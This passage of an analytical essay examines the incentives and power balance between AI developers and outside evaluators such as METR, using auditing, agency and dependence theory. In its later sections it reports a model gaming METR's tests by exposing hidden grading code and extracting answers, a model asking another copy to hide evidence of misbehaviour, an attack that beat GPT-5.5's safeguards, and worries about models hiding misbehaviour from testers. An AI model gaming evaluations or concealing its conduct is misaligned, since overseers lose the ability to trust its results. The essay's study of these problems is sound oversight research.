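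The calculation also applies to evaluators that take no fees. METR values a client for future access to its models and the free tokens that come with it. If a developer stops sharing its unreleased models, METR can't buy access to them. But an unpaid evaluator with a public mission loses something by burying a finding even if nobody finds out, because doing so defeats the purpose of its work. If m is that loss, measured in clients, burying the finding is worthwhile for the evaluator only when n × p + m is less than 1. When n is 4, an m of ½ lowers the threshold for p from 25% to 12.5%. If m is 1 or more, burying the finding is never worthwhile.

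A mission doesn't always keep an evaluator honest, though. The evaluator may persuade itself that softening one finding is justified if doing so preserves its access to test a more dangerous model next year. That would make m smaller, perhaps negative, without anybody at the evaluator feeling corrupt.

### Does an honest report cost the auditor a client?

The 1/n result assumes that the client always leaves after an honest report. If the client leaves only half the time, the evaluator loses half a client on average, and the threshold falls to 1/(2n). With four clients, the threshold is 12.5% instead of 25%.

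Evidence from other audit markets supports a weaker version of the assumption. *Contagious Deregulation* examines a reform that relaxed the rules for smaller grants and so reduced the demand for audits. The affected auditors lost between 1.6 and 1.9 clients on average, then issued fewer negative audits on larger grants, which the reform had not touched. The paper attributes this to auditors competing for clients by being lenient, and finds that a negative audit hurts the auditor who issues it. This suggests that auditors become more lenient when they are short of work, which would be a problem in a crowded market of AI evaluators.

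Reynolds and Francis (2000), in *Does Size Matter?*, studied the American clients of the five largest accounting firms in the 1996 financial year and found the opposite of what fear of losing a client would predict. Each firm's largest client accounted for less than 0.2% of the sales the firm audited, but the average client accounted for about 8% of the sales audited by its local office. If auditors were tempted to go easy on large clients, it should have shown up in the local offices, which sign the contracts and issue the reports.

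In a study of 2,439 companies with losses or negative cash flow, auditors had warned that 224 might not survive the next year. The clients that mattered most to an audit office were more likely to receive such a warning, the opposite of what would be expected if auditors were protecting their income. In a broader sample, important clients also had less freedom to adjust their reported earnings.

Reynolds and Francis explain this by what an auditor loses if it is caught, since a failed audit of a large company attracts more attention and bigger lawsuits. They calculate that a claim for a 10% fall in the value of General Motors would have exceeded the worldwide annual revenue of any of the five firms. In the formula, p and the loss from exposure both rise with the importance of the client, and they can rise faster than the fees. Lennox, in *Are large auditors more accurate than small auditors?*,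 also found that large auditors' reports were better signals of financial distress, as DeAngelo's argument predicts. Two years after Reynolds and Francis wrote, one of the five firms, Arthur Andersen, collapsed over its audits of the energy company Enron and lost its thousands of other clients.

The protection that Reynolds and Francis describe may be weaker for AI evaluators. Investors who lose money can sue an auditor, but who could sue an evaluator over an inadequate test of a model is much less clear. The chance of exposure also depends on the kind of work. If an evaluator hides a way around a released model's safeguards, users may well discover it within days, but if it hides a problem it found in the developer's internal records, outsiders may never see the evidence.

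When an unreported problem comes to light, an outsider can't easily tell whether the auditor missed it or hid it. According to Simunic and Stein, DeAngelo's second paper defines audit quality as the probability, in the market's judgement, that an auditor will both discover a problem and report it. An auditor that discovers 80% of problems and reports 90% of those therefore reports 72% of all problems. Simunic and Stein also object to DeAngelo's basic premise, because nobody had shown that auditors learn enough in the first year to create the profits at stake.

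### Hiring someone who knows more

Agency theory was developed to explain the relationship between owners and managers, and tends to assume that the principal could direct the agent if it could see what the agent was doing. Sharma (1997), in *Professional as agent*, argues that hiring a professional firm for knowledge-intensive work is intrinsically different. A patient who watches an entire operation still can't say whether the surgeon did it well. The client can neither direct the expert nor judge the result, so monitoring is of little use.

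Dawson, Watson and Boudreau (2010), in *Information Asymmetry in Information Systems Consulting*, trace the difficulty to tacit knowledge, which a contract can't easily govern because experts can't fully put it into words. But they also criticise Sharma's line of work for ignoring formal contracts. An evaluation contract can require a tester to record every attempt, even though it can't specify the hunch that leads the tester to try an unusual attack.

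Other restraints can partly make up for a client's inability to judge an expert's work. Boyce argues in *The Professions as Knowledge Exchange Systems* that professional bodies make it easier to trade in expert knowledge by codifying parts of it and committing their members to ethical principles. Other surgeons can also judge a surgeon's work when the patient can't. An expert who wants the respect of peers, and future clients, has reason to do the job properly even when the present client wouldn't notice poor work.

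These restraints are only partly in place for AI evaluators. SecureBio publishes rules for its own conduct, and the International Network has issued guidance, but the field has not yet agreed on its basic terms. Peer review is also difficult because a second evaluator can repeat a test only if it has the same version of the model with the same safeguards removed. Before release, the developer that engaged the first evaluator decides who gets that version.

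Sharma's objection also applies less to developers than to ordinary clients. As Fortune notes, most of the expertise in the safety of the most capable models is inside the companies that build them. A developer can often judge an evaluator's methods well, and it knows things about the model that the evaluator doesn't. *Professional as Agent and Co-Producer* (2016) finds a contradiction in the common view that professional services depend on the expert knowing more than the client, since the two create the value together. In the Codex-Max evaluation, for example, METR supplied the tests and OpenAI warned of the bug that might have spoiled them.

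The public is in much the same position as Sharma's client. It can't direct the evaluator and can rarely judge the report, so it has to rely on reputation and professional norms. Any power an evaluator gets from its superior knowledge is mainly power over its readers.

### Delegation and conflicting aims

The agency account also requires that someone engaged the evaluator. That is true of METR's partnerships with developers, but no developer asked for its three reports on downloadable Chinese models. One could call METR's donors the principals in those cases, since they pay for the work and presumably want the truth. This keeps the theory applicable but weakens it, because the donors have no say over whether a developer shares its next model. When a developer does engage an evaluator, it delegates choices about how to test and what to conclude, but usually not the authority to stop a release.

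The account also requires that the principal and the agent want different things, but a developer's wants are harder to describe than a single employer's. Jensen and Meckling warn against treating a company as a person with its own intentions, and describe it instead as a set of contracts among people whose aims conflict. A developer's safety staff may want the evaluator to find the worst flaw in the model, while the people responsible for the launch would prefer a short report and an early finish. If the safety staff choose the evaluator and receive its findings, its next contract may depend on having written a damaging report, whereas the same report could end its work for the developer if the launch team has that role.

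## Power as the other side's dependence

METR takes no money from developers, but it can test an unreleased model only if the developer shares it. Agency theory is awkward to apply to this relationship because it first requires deciding who engaged whom. *Power-Dependence Relations* (Emerson, 1962) sets out a theory of power that requires neither a principal nor a contract. Under this theory, METR and a developer each have power over the other to the extent that the other needs something from them.

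### Stake and availability

Emerson argued that calling a person powerful means little without specifying over whom, because someone who dominates one neighbour may defer to another. He therefore objected to treating power as a possession, as researchers do when they rank the most powerful people in a town. The same developer might have great power over a small nonprofit that needs its models, but much less over a government institute with classified knowledge that the developer can't get elsewhere.

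He defined the dependence of one party, A, on another, B, by two things. It rises with A's stake in goals that B can help or hinder. It falls with the availability of those goals outside the relationship, allowing for what it would cost A to pursue them there. The power of A over B is the amount of resistance from B that A could overcome. The theory then consists of two equations:

Power of A over B = dependence of B on A

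Power of B over A = dependence of A on B

Emerson's measure of how easily a party can achieve its goals elsewhere is close to the outside option in Nash's formula, but his goals include respect and friendship as well as things with a price. This makes his theory useful for analyzing evaluators whose main reward is access.

Power in this sense can exist without being used, and it shows only when one party demands something the other would rather not give. A developer that has never asked an evaluator to remove a paragraph may still be able to get one removed.

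Two parties can both have a lot of power over each other. Suppose an evaluator's dependence on a developer is 8 on a scale of 10, and the developer's dependence on the evaluator is 3. The developer has what Emerson calls a power advantage, here of 5. If a scandal then raises the developer's dependence to 8, the advantage disappears, but each side can now demand a lot from the other and has more to lose from a quarrel.

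### Changing the balance

Emerson thought that unequal relationships were unstable, because the stronger party is tempted to use its advantage and the weaker one looks for relief. The easiest relief is what he called cost reduction, in which the weaker party changes its own values so that the other's demands hurt less. An evaluator that repeatedly gets three days with a model might come to believe that three days is enough. It could then sincerely say that it felt no pressure, but the developer would be just as able to offer two days next time.

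Changing the balance of power requires changing one side's dependence on the other. Each side's dependence has two components, so Emerson identified four ways to do this.

The weaker party can withdraw by caring less about what the stronger one controls. An evaluator might stop testing models before release and study only those that anyone can download. It would escape the developer's power but abandon the work that made it useful. Emerson expected people to withdraw mainly when circumstances prevented the other three responses.

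An evaluator can also depend less on any one developer by working with others. METR has worked with five large developers, so it could lose one and continue. How much this helps depends on what METR is trying to learn. A model from Anthropic is a fair substitute for one from OpenAI if METR wants to know how fast AI systems are becoming able to work without human help. But if it wants to know whether OpenAI's next model is safe to release, only OpenAI can supply the model.

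Emerson used an example about children to show how alternatives affect power. A and B are each other's only playmates until C moves into the neighbourhood and befriends A. A now has another playmate and B doesn't, so A gradually comes to dominate B. B can restore the balance by befriending C. A developer that takes on a second evaluator is in A's position, but the first evaluator can't do what B did, because another evaluator has no unreleased models to share.

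The two evaluators could, however, form a coalition and deal with the stronger party as a single body. If every evaluator the public trusts refused to test without a right to publish, a developer that rejected this condition would have no publicly trusted evaluator. A joint public letter is a looser form of coalition, because a signatory can still accept worse terms in private. Emerson reports that in his experiments the weak formed coalitions to control the strong, and that the member who depended least on a coalition received the largest rewards within it. Among evaluators, that member would probably be one with secure donations and several developers already willing to work with it.

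The fourth way is to give the stronger party status, which increases its stake in the relationship. Emerson observes that prestige works well for this because many people value it highly and it is easy to give. An evaluator could publish a ranking of developers by how much access they grant. A developer at the top would have a reason to keep the evaluator's good opinion. The evaluator would have to give credit only for access, not for the safety of the developer's model.

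### Auditors and their clients

Accounting scholars were applying similar ideas to auditors by the 1970s. Goldman and Barlev (1974) modelled what happens when a company presses its auditor for a report that departs from professional standards. According to Loeb's comment on their paper, the auditor's response depends on the relative power of the two parties. The company's power comes from its managers' ability to hire the auditor, dismiss it and set its conditions of employment. Nichols and Price (1976) also linked an auditor's ability to withstand pressure to the client's sources of power, using concepts from exchange theory, which treats a relationship as a trade of benefits that each party compares with its alternatives.

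The calculation about an auditor with n clients counted only what the auditor would lose, but the client may also have something to lose. A company that would struggle to find another auditor before its accounts are due may accept an unwelcome report and stay. A lack of available rivals could therefore protect an auditor's honesty as effectively as having many clients does.

Goldman and Barlev also argued, according to Loeb, that a client has least power over an auditor who provides non-routine services mainly for the client's own benefit. Emerson's two ingredients suggest why. A company's managers may care little about a standard audit, which mostly serves investors and which many firms can supply. They have a larger stake in specialised help with their own problem, and fewer people can provide it. By the same reasoning, a developer that wants a short favourable paragraph for its system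 card can choose from many evaluators, while one that wants to know why its safeguards keep failing may need a particular team.

An evaluator might therefore strengthen its position by combining public reports with private diagnostic work. But the private work also makes the evaluator more dependent on the developer if it comes to rely on the income. Whether the combination helps depends on which side would find the other harder to replace, and that could change within a few years as the evaluator hires staff whose salaries it has to cover.

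### When expertise gives power

In 1956, the sociologist Michel Crozier began a survey in French tobacco factories (Musselin, 2024, *Michel Crozier*) that became a classic study of experts and the people who depend on them. According to the teaching case *Les ateliers du Monopole Industriel*, each workshop had between 60 and 120 production workers and about a dozen maintenance workers, and every maintenance worker had sole charge of three machines. Rules governed almost everything, from output targets to the order in which people could claim a vacant post.

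The rules could not prevent machines from breaking down. If a stoppage lasted less than an hour and a half, the production workers had to work harder to make up the lost output. If it lasted longer, they could end up doing dull work in an annexe for less pay. How soon they got back to normal depended on one maintenance worker.

The maintenance workers had no formal authority over the production workers, but regarded them as subordinates and often interfered in their work. They also held the positions of responsibility in the trade unions. The workshop heads were nominally in charge but mattered much less to the production workers, because the rules left the heads little to decide.

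In the survey, only 33% of production workers said that the maintenance staff did what they could to repair machines quickly. About half (52%) said that their colleagues got on well with the maintenance workers, but 84% said that they themselves got on well with the one they dealt with. The machine operators, who needed the repairs most directly, complained less about slowness than the workers who collected the output. One explanation is that people are reluctant to criticise someone they depend on. An evaluator that praises a developer's cooperation may be withholding criticism for the same reason, so interviews could make the relationship look more balanced than it is.

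Crozier concluded in *The Bureaucratic System of Organization*, a chapter of his 1964 book on bureaucracy, that in an organisation where nearly everything is predictable, those who control a remaining source of uncertainty have power over the people it affects. The fewer such sources there are, the more power each one gives. Experts benefit from this only while nobody can reduce their task to rules. A good repair manual, and permission for the machine operators to use it, would have threatened the maintenance workers' position.

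If an evaluator publishes its methods in enough detail for others to repeat its tests, readers have more reason to trust the results, but the developer can also run the tests without the evaluator. SecureBio keeps part of its method from developers by using private questions.

Evaluators also do not control most of the uncertainty in an evaluation. In the Codex-Max work, OpenAI controlled the choice of checkpoint and permission to publish, while METR mainly controlled its own conclusion. Musselin explains Crozier's view that people who depend less on others can behave less predictably, which lets them bargain over their cooperation. A developer that is confident an evaluator will accept the usual terms does not have to worry about such unpredictability.

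In *A Strategic Contingencies' Theory of Intraorganizational Power* (1971), Hickson, Hinings and colleagues developed Crozier's idea into a theory of why some departments have more power than others. They proposed that a department's power comes from a combination of how well it copes with uncertainty, how central it is to other departments' work and how hard it is to replace.

A team that tests for biological dangers can illustrate the combination. The team copes with uncertainty if the developer doesn't know how much the model would help a novice and the team can find out. It is central if the decision to release the model waits for the answer. It is hard to replace if neither the developer's staff nor a rival could do the work in time. If the team isn't central, even an excellent report may arrive after the launch. With gpt-oss, OpenAI had the infrastructure to run the hostile retraining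 itself, so it needed outside experts only to review the experiments.

Tests have given the theory some support. In *Power and Uncertainty in Organizations*, Hickson (1989) recalls that the research team made its predictions before testing them on small breweries and packaging factories, chosen because they all had the same easily understood departments. The results were clear. In *The Strategic Contingencies Theory Of Power*, Saunders (1990) used questionnaires and interviews with 54 administrators at five universities and found partial support for a modified version of the theory. These studies all examined units within organisations, whereas an evaluator is outside the developer, which can often do without it, so the results apply to evaluators only by analogy.

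Critics had accused earlier theories of this type of neglecting how people use power to shape an organisation, and Clegg argues in *A sociological critique of an organizational theory of power* that the new theory is open to similar criticism. The criticism has force for AI evaluations because the developer usually decides how central an evaluator is. Outside tests can affect a release decision if the developer schedules them before it, but the same expertise counts for much less if they come afterwards. The evaluator's centrality, which the theory treats as a cause of its power, is therefore partly a result of the developer's power.

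### What each side needs from the other

The table applies Emerson's two questions to the main things that pass between a developer and an evaluator.

| What one side needs | How much it matters | Where else it can get it |
|---|---|---|
| **Evaluator needs from developer** | | |
| The unreleased model | Essential for tests before release | Nowhere for that model; other developers for comparable ones |
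| A version without safeguards, or with visible reasoning | High when looking for hidden abilities or scheming | Some downloadable models |
| Internal records and answers from staff | Essential for reviewing a risk report; lower for a simple capability test | Almost nowhere |
| Tokens or computing credits | High for long tasks | Donors or other clients could pay |
| Fees | None for METR; high for an evaluator with no other income | Donors, other clients, other lines of business |
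| Permission to publish | High if the evaluator's purpose is to inform the public | Nowhere, once it has signed away the right |
| **Developer needs from evaluator** | | |
| A verdict that outsiders believe | Rises when customers, insurers or officials have doubts | Other trusted evaluators; its own staff can't supply it |
| Specialist tests | High in fields the developer knows poorly | Rival evaluators, government institutes, new recruits |
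| Extra testers at busy times | Moderate | Contractors |
| Warning of a serious flaw | High if the developer would act on it | Its own tests, or users' reports after release |
| An audit required by law | Essential where such a law applies | Any other auditor who qualifies |
| Silence about trade secrets | High once the evaluator has seen them | Nowhere; it can only enforce the contract |

The last column leans in the developer's favour, though counting rows can mislead because one essential item can outweigh several useful ones. Most of what the evaluator needs has a single supplier, while the developer can get most of what it needs from several. The main exception is a believable verdict, but the developer depends on the evaluator for that only to the extent that the people it wants to convince have doubts.

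The balance also changes during an engagement. Before signing, the evaluator wants access and has provided nothing the developer relies on. A month later, the evaluator knows the model's weaknesses and perhaps some trade secrets, and the developer depends on it to keep them confidential. A developer therefore benefits from settling publication rights at the start, when it depends on the evaluator least. An evaluator would benefit from leaving some terms open until it has findings, but few developers would hand over an unreleased model without settling them first. The evaluator's later advantage is also limited if it hopes to test the developer's next model, because it will need access again.

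### Could the theory be wrong?

A sceptic could object that dependence can explain any outcome. If an evaluator accepts a redaction, it must have depended on the developer, and if it refuses and gets its way, the developer must have depended on it. This explanation is circular when the outcome is the only evidence of dependence.

Emerson's definitions avoid circularity in principle, since stake and availability are different from the resistance that a party overcomes. However, he offered no standard way to measure stake or availability, and held that no single measure could suit every setting. He also conceded that the two overlap when a group depends on a member, because how important the group considers that member's role depends partly on how scarce such people are. The same could be true of a developer that values an evaluator's approval because few evaluators can give it.

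His experiments are more encouraging. People conformed more to a group when they had a greater stake in it, and less when other groups accepted them. A researcher can record people's stake in the group and their acceptance by other groups without looking at how much they conformed.

A researcher could measure each side's dependence in a similar way before talks over an evaluation begin. The researcher could ask the developer how many evaluators could do the same tests by the launch date, whether the launch will wait for the results, and whether any law, insurer or large customer requires them. The evaluator could report how much of its planned work needs unreleased models and how many developers would supply them. Four in five of METR's past reports came from partnerships with developers, which is a crude proxy for the share of its work that needs unreleased models. Ahituv and Carmi (2007),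 building on the work of Hickson and colleagues, suggest a way to measure a unit's relative power from the information it has. A comparable index for an evaluation might list the facts that matter to the result and note which side has each one.

The researcher would then need each side's opening demands and the final contract. Someone who had not seen the dependence scores should judge which side conceded more. If the less dependent side did no better over a few dozen negotiations, that would cast serious doubt on the theory. The main obstacle is that contracts are confidential, but a developer and an evaluator could deposit their answers with a third party, which would release them years later.

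The prediction that dependence leads to deference has already failed once. It implies that audit offices should be more lenient with the clients that matter most to them, but Reynolds and Francis found them stricter. A defender of Emerson could answer that the auditors also depended on staying out of court. This is probably right, but it works as a prediction only if the risk of lawsuits is counted as a dependence before the results are known. Otherwise, the defender can explain away any failed prediction by naming something else that one side needed.

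### Four changes that could separate the accounts

The next table compares the dependence account with agency theory. It treats the developer as the principal and, at first, counts only money as payment.

| Change | Evaluator as the developer's agent | Power as dependence |
|---|---|---|
| The evaluator takes no fee but needs access | It defers less, because the developer has no pay to withhold | It still defers if it can't get the access elsewhere |
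| An incident raises the developer's need for credibility | The developer orders deeper and better-documented work, and grants whatever makes the report more convincing | The evaluator wins better terms of every kind, provided few others are as credible |
| More evaluators enter the field | The developer can compare their work and replace those that don't do as it wants | The developer concedes less, unless the evaluators act together or readers distrust the newcomers |
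| Evaluators gain expertise | The developer finds their work harder to judge, so they have more discretion | They gain power only if the developer needs the expertise, its decisions wait for it and it can't easily get it elsewhere |

The accounts agree most closely about new entrants, and evidence from financial auditing partly supports them. *Client Confusion*, from the Smith School of Business, reports that auditors were quite willing to drop clients when they had more work than they could manage. Since the mid-1970s there have been far more auditors than clients, and commercial pressure has grown. Governments also began to let auditors advertise and pursue each other's clients. Because most of an audit firm's costs are fixed, a firm could justify a low price for almost any single engagement. Evaluators may face the same pressure, since a set of tests can cost a lot to build and relatively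 little to run again.

After an incident, both accounts predict that the developer will grant more access. Concessions that don't improve the report can distinguish the two accounts. If the evaluator also obtains free tokens for its own unrelated research, its stronger position explains that concession, while the developer's need for a convincing report does not. A developer with several trusted evaluators to choose from should make no such concession, even if it desperately needs a convincing report.

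The accounts differ more sharply on expertise, though they are partly about different outcomes. If an evaluator became the world's best at testing for a danger the developer considers remote, agency theory implies that the developer could not easily tell whether the evaluator had tested well. The developer might therefore have to leave the methods to the evaluator, but it would have no reason to offer more time or wider publication rights. On the dependence account, the evaluator's terms would improve only when the developer, or someone the developer has to satisfy, began to worry about that danger.

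Agency theory and Emerson's theory disagree about unpaid evaluators largely because of what they count as payment. Jensen and Meckling's definition of an agent does not require payment in money, so an agency theorist can treat access as a form of payment, which the developer can withhold just as it can withhold a fee. Agency theory then predicts the same deference as Emerson's theory.

If a developer pays an evaluator less, a donor can make up the difference and the evaluator can run the same tests. But if the developer shares less of its model, the tests get worse, and no donor can supply the missing access. A public fund that covered every evaluator's costs would free those that now depend on developers' fees, but METR would still have to ask developers for access to the next model.

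## What each side knows that the other does not

AI developers have their own testing teams and know their products better than any outsider can. This makes them unusual clients, because people usually hire experts who know more than they do. Evaluators still know some things that developers don't, but they are missing more information than developers are.

### Two stocks of knowledge

The developer knows how it made the model. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) lists facts that a developer may want to keep secret, including the architecture, the training data, the training methods and the exact version under test. All of these would help an evaluator interpret its results. GPT-4, for instance, could draw a unicorn in a programming language meant for technical diagrams. This is less impressive if the training data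 contained many such drawings, and only someone who can search the data can find out.

Developers also learn how to get the best performance from their models. OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 did better at long hacking exercises when the software running it condensed earlier work to keep the relevant details available. An evaluator that doesn't know this will underestimate the model, so OpenAI now gives evaluators guidance on such matters.

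Some facts about a model emerge only when the company's own staff use it. OpenAI told METR about incidents it had found by monitoring internal use, including attempts by a model to have another copy of itself hide evidence of misbehaviour. METR had no way to discover these incidents on its own.

Even when a developer shares information generously, the evaluator still lacks some of what the developer knows. Between August and October 2026, METR studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, using internal data and interviews with staff. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR acknowledging that its understanding of possible bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information. Anthropic also withheld a few items that it considered too sensitive, and an evaluator in this position can't know whether seeing another document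 would change its understanding again.

Evaluators are better placed than developers to compare companies. For METR's exercise in February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models. None of the four can see the others' unreleased models. Confidentiality prevents METR from telling one company what it saw at another, but METR can recognise when one company's result is unusual compared with the others.

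Specialists can also find flaws that a developer has missed, even in safeguards the developer designed and understands. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), experts at the UK's AI Security Institute needed six hours to find the attack that defeated OpenAI's safeguards against hacking requests in GPT-5.5.

An outside evaluator sometimes adds judgement about evidence the developer already has. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic's February 2026 report did not adequately support its claim that the risk was very low.

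| Subject | The developer | The evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| The model's construction | Knows the data, architecture and training methods | Knows what the developer discloses |
| Getting the model's best performance | Knows which settings and software suit it | Knows what has worked on other companies' models |
| Behaviour inside the company | Has logs and records of incidents | Sees what the developer shares |
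| Rivals' unreleased models | Has little information | May have tested several, under confidentiality |
| Test questions | Knows the public ones | Also knows its own private ones |
| A specialist field such as biosecurity | Depends on whom it has recruited | Often strong in one or two fields |

Hiring biologists or hackers would not give a developer a comparison with rivals' unreleased models or a test its own staff have never seen.

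### Knowing and being believed

After the AI Security Institute reported its attack on GPT-5.5, OpenAI said that it had dealt with the problem and that its own testers had confirmed the final safeguards blocked every serious hacking attack OpenAI had verified. The institute could not properly test the final version. OpenAI may have been right and had excellent evidence, but as Transformer pointed out, everyone else had only the company's word for it.

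Knowledge alone doesn't make a developer's statement believable. Suppose that 80 of every 100 new models are safe, and that the developers know which ones but call all 100 safe. A reader learns nothing from these statements and remains 80% confident that any given model is safe.

Suppose an honest evaluator tests all 100 models and detects 18 of the 20 unsafe ones. It approves the other 82, of which 80 are safe, so its approval raises the reader's confidence that a model is safe to about 98%. If the same evaluator keeps quiet about half of the dangers it detects, it approves 91 models, and the reader's confidence rises only to 88%. An honest evaluator with half the skill detects nine unsafe models and also approves 91. A reader who knew these rates would trust the two evaluators' approvals equally, so a developer that wants a believable verdict has as much reason to look for honesty as for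 skill.

Brundage and colleagues cite polling in which Americans preferred independent expert evaluation to self-assessment by companies, and even to direct testing by the government. They attribute this confidence to the fact that an evaluator's whole reputation depends on accurate assessments. The argument depends on someone managing the evaluator's conflicts of interest. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) describes a growing literature that ties credibility to whether outsiders can examine models independently of the developers.

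METR's study of Anthropic shows how an evaluator can add credibility without adding much knowledge. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. On those points, METR mostly told Anthropic what it already believed, but gave the public a source other than Anthropic. METR also judged that Anthropic's public risk report in August had understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

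### Who can't judge the quality?

Some services, unlike a restaurant meal, are hard to judge even after the buyer has received them. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, called such hidden qualities credence qualities, and economists now call the services credence goods. In one of their examples, a patient whose appendix is removed feels the same afterwards whether or not it was diseased, so he never learns whether he needed the operation.

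An expert can exploit this ignorance by doing too little, doing too much or charging for work he hasn't done. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) shows when the market prevents such cheating. The right prices can remove the incentive to cheat if customers can verify which service they received, are sufficiently alike and stay with the expert who made the diagnosis.

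Suppose a short test costs an evaluator 2 and a thorough one costs 6. At fees of 4 and 7, the evaluator makes a profit of 2 on the short test and 1 on the thorough one, so it has a reason to say the short test is enough. At fees of 3 and 7, it makes 1 either way and can recommend whichever test is right for the model. Making an expert liable for doing too little can also keep the expert honest, even if the customer can't see what was done.

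The developer is only partly like the patient, because its staff can check some of the evaluator's work. If the evaluator reports an attack on the safeguards, they can repeat it. A clean result is harder to judge, but they can compare it with their own tests.

The public fits the definition much better, since its members may never learn whether the verdict was right. If an evaluator calls the risk of a catastrophe very low and none follows, that doesn't show the evaluator was right, because there would most likely have been no catastrophe even if the true risk was 5%.

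Redaction makes the problem worse. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) said the public therefore has to trust METR's judgement more than is ideal. Dulleck and Kerschbamer's remedies protect the developer better than the reader, because they rely on customers who can verify the service or hold the expert liable.

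### When readers take silence as bad news

Readers can sometimes learn from what a developer chooses not to publish. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) and *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) showed that a seller can't gain by hiding evidence about its product if buyers know it has the evidence and can recognise it as genuine. Economists call this reasoning unravelling.

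In a simple example, an evaluator rates a model's safety as high, medium or low, each rating is equally likely, and customers would pay 90, 60 or 30 respectively. The developer may publish the rating or withhold it, but can't falsify it. If every developer stayed silent, customers would pay the average, 60. A developer with a high rating would do better to publish and collect 90. Customers would then assume that a silent developer had a medium or low rating and would offer 45, so a developer with a medium rating would publish too. Only low ratings would then stay hidden, so customers would pay 30 for a model without a published rating, the same as for a model with a published low rating.

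If markets for AI models worked this way, an evaluator would have little need to bargain for the right to publish, because a developer that withheld the findings would suffer as much as if it had released them.

The reasoning fails when customers can't tell whether an evaluation took place, a case that Ronald Dye analysed in 1985. Suppose evaluators have tested half of all models, chosen regardless of quality. Of every 12 models, six are unrated, two are rated high, two medium and two low. The developers with high and medium ratings publish them. That leaves eight silent developers, six with untested models worth 60 on average and two with models worth 30. Customers can't tell them apart, so they offer the average value, 52.5, for each. A developer with a low rating gains 22.5 by hiding it.

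If evaluators tested nine models in ten, a developer's silence would look much more suspicious. Customers would offer a silent developer 37.5, and hiding a low rating would gain it only 7.5. Evaluators therefore have a reason to bargain for permission to announce that an evaluation took place, even if they can't win the right to publish its results. Under a strict confidentiality agreement, outsiders may never hear of an evaluation, and a "silent exit option" like the one in METR's pilot adds to their uncertainty.

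Developers can also withhold evidence for innocent reasons. McCandlish said that the evidence Anthropic removed was commercially sensitive and might show other companies how to go faster. If this is plausible, readers can't treat a gap in the report as proof of bad news. METR's agreement did let it tell readers whether its findings depended significantly on redacted information.

Unravelling also requires evidence with a clear meaning. Customers can punish a developer for hiding a low rating only if the evaluator can tell a low rating from a high one.

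### Three measurements of GPT-5.6 Sol

When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI gave it the final model, a version without guardrails, raw reasoning traces, and a guide to running the model in OpenAI's coding software. OpenAI also updated its answers to a questionnaire from METR's earlier pilot.

METR used its standard measure, the time horizon, which is how long a person needs for tasks that a model has an even chance of completing. It had recently improved the test by enlarging the set from 170 tasks to 228 and raising the number that take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31 (METR, 2026).

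METR caught Sol cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same basic software. In one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests that would decide its score. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR treated such attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
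|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual method | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the tasks' reliable range |

METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Counting the cheating attempts as failures may understate Sol's ability, since it might have solved some of the tasks honestly. Discarding them left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks. The upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work. Counting the attempts as successes credits Sol with work it didn't do. METR added that the wording of prompts and instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so the test itself may have caused part of the problem.

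An evaluator can't put much pressure on a developer with a result like this. At 11.3 hours, Sol was roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released months earlier, while 270 hours is nearly seven working weeks, as Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* observes. People could cite the low figure to support releasing the model or the high one to oppose it, and METR's tests could not settle the argument.

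METR still judged that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models and would not enable fully automated AI research. It based this on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had given it. The weakness of METR's own measurement thus made it more dependent on the company it was evaluating and limited what it could confirm. METR believed that Sol fell short of "Critical", the top level for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) makes the stronger claim that Sol did not reach "High", the level below.

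Sol was an extreme case of a wider problem. OpenAI notes that METR's estimate for GPT-5.4 fell from about 13 hours to about 6 when METR removed the cheating from its results. For Claude Opus 4.6, METR estimated 12 hours, with a margin of error from 5 to 66 hours. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) explains that the upper limit was difficult to set because the model solved some of METR's hardest tasks. David Rein of METR stressed that the measurement was very noisy.

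METR (2026) tried other methods in its September evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, using five tasks, one of which was a restricted version of a public contest to train a small language model quickly. Two months later, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reported that the abilities most relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure.

METR's expertise mattered, since a careless evaluator might have missed the cheating and published 270 hours. But METR chiefly learned that its number was unreliable, and the value of that knowledge depends on who bears the burden of proof. If a developer had to show that a model was safe before releasing it, an unreliable test result would hold up the launch, and the developer would badly need someone who could fix the test. If the developer may release the model unless somebody shows that it is dangerous,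 the same doubt leaves the developer no worse off.

Better tasks would solve only part of the problem. METR was reassured that OpenAI had detected and shared Sol's bad behaviour, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. A later model that appeared to behave much better could worry METR more, since it might have learned to avoid detection. METR says that testing before release can't show whether such a model behaves better or only hides its bad behaviour, and that finding out requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

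### Keeping the tests secret

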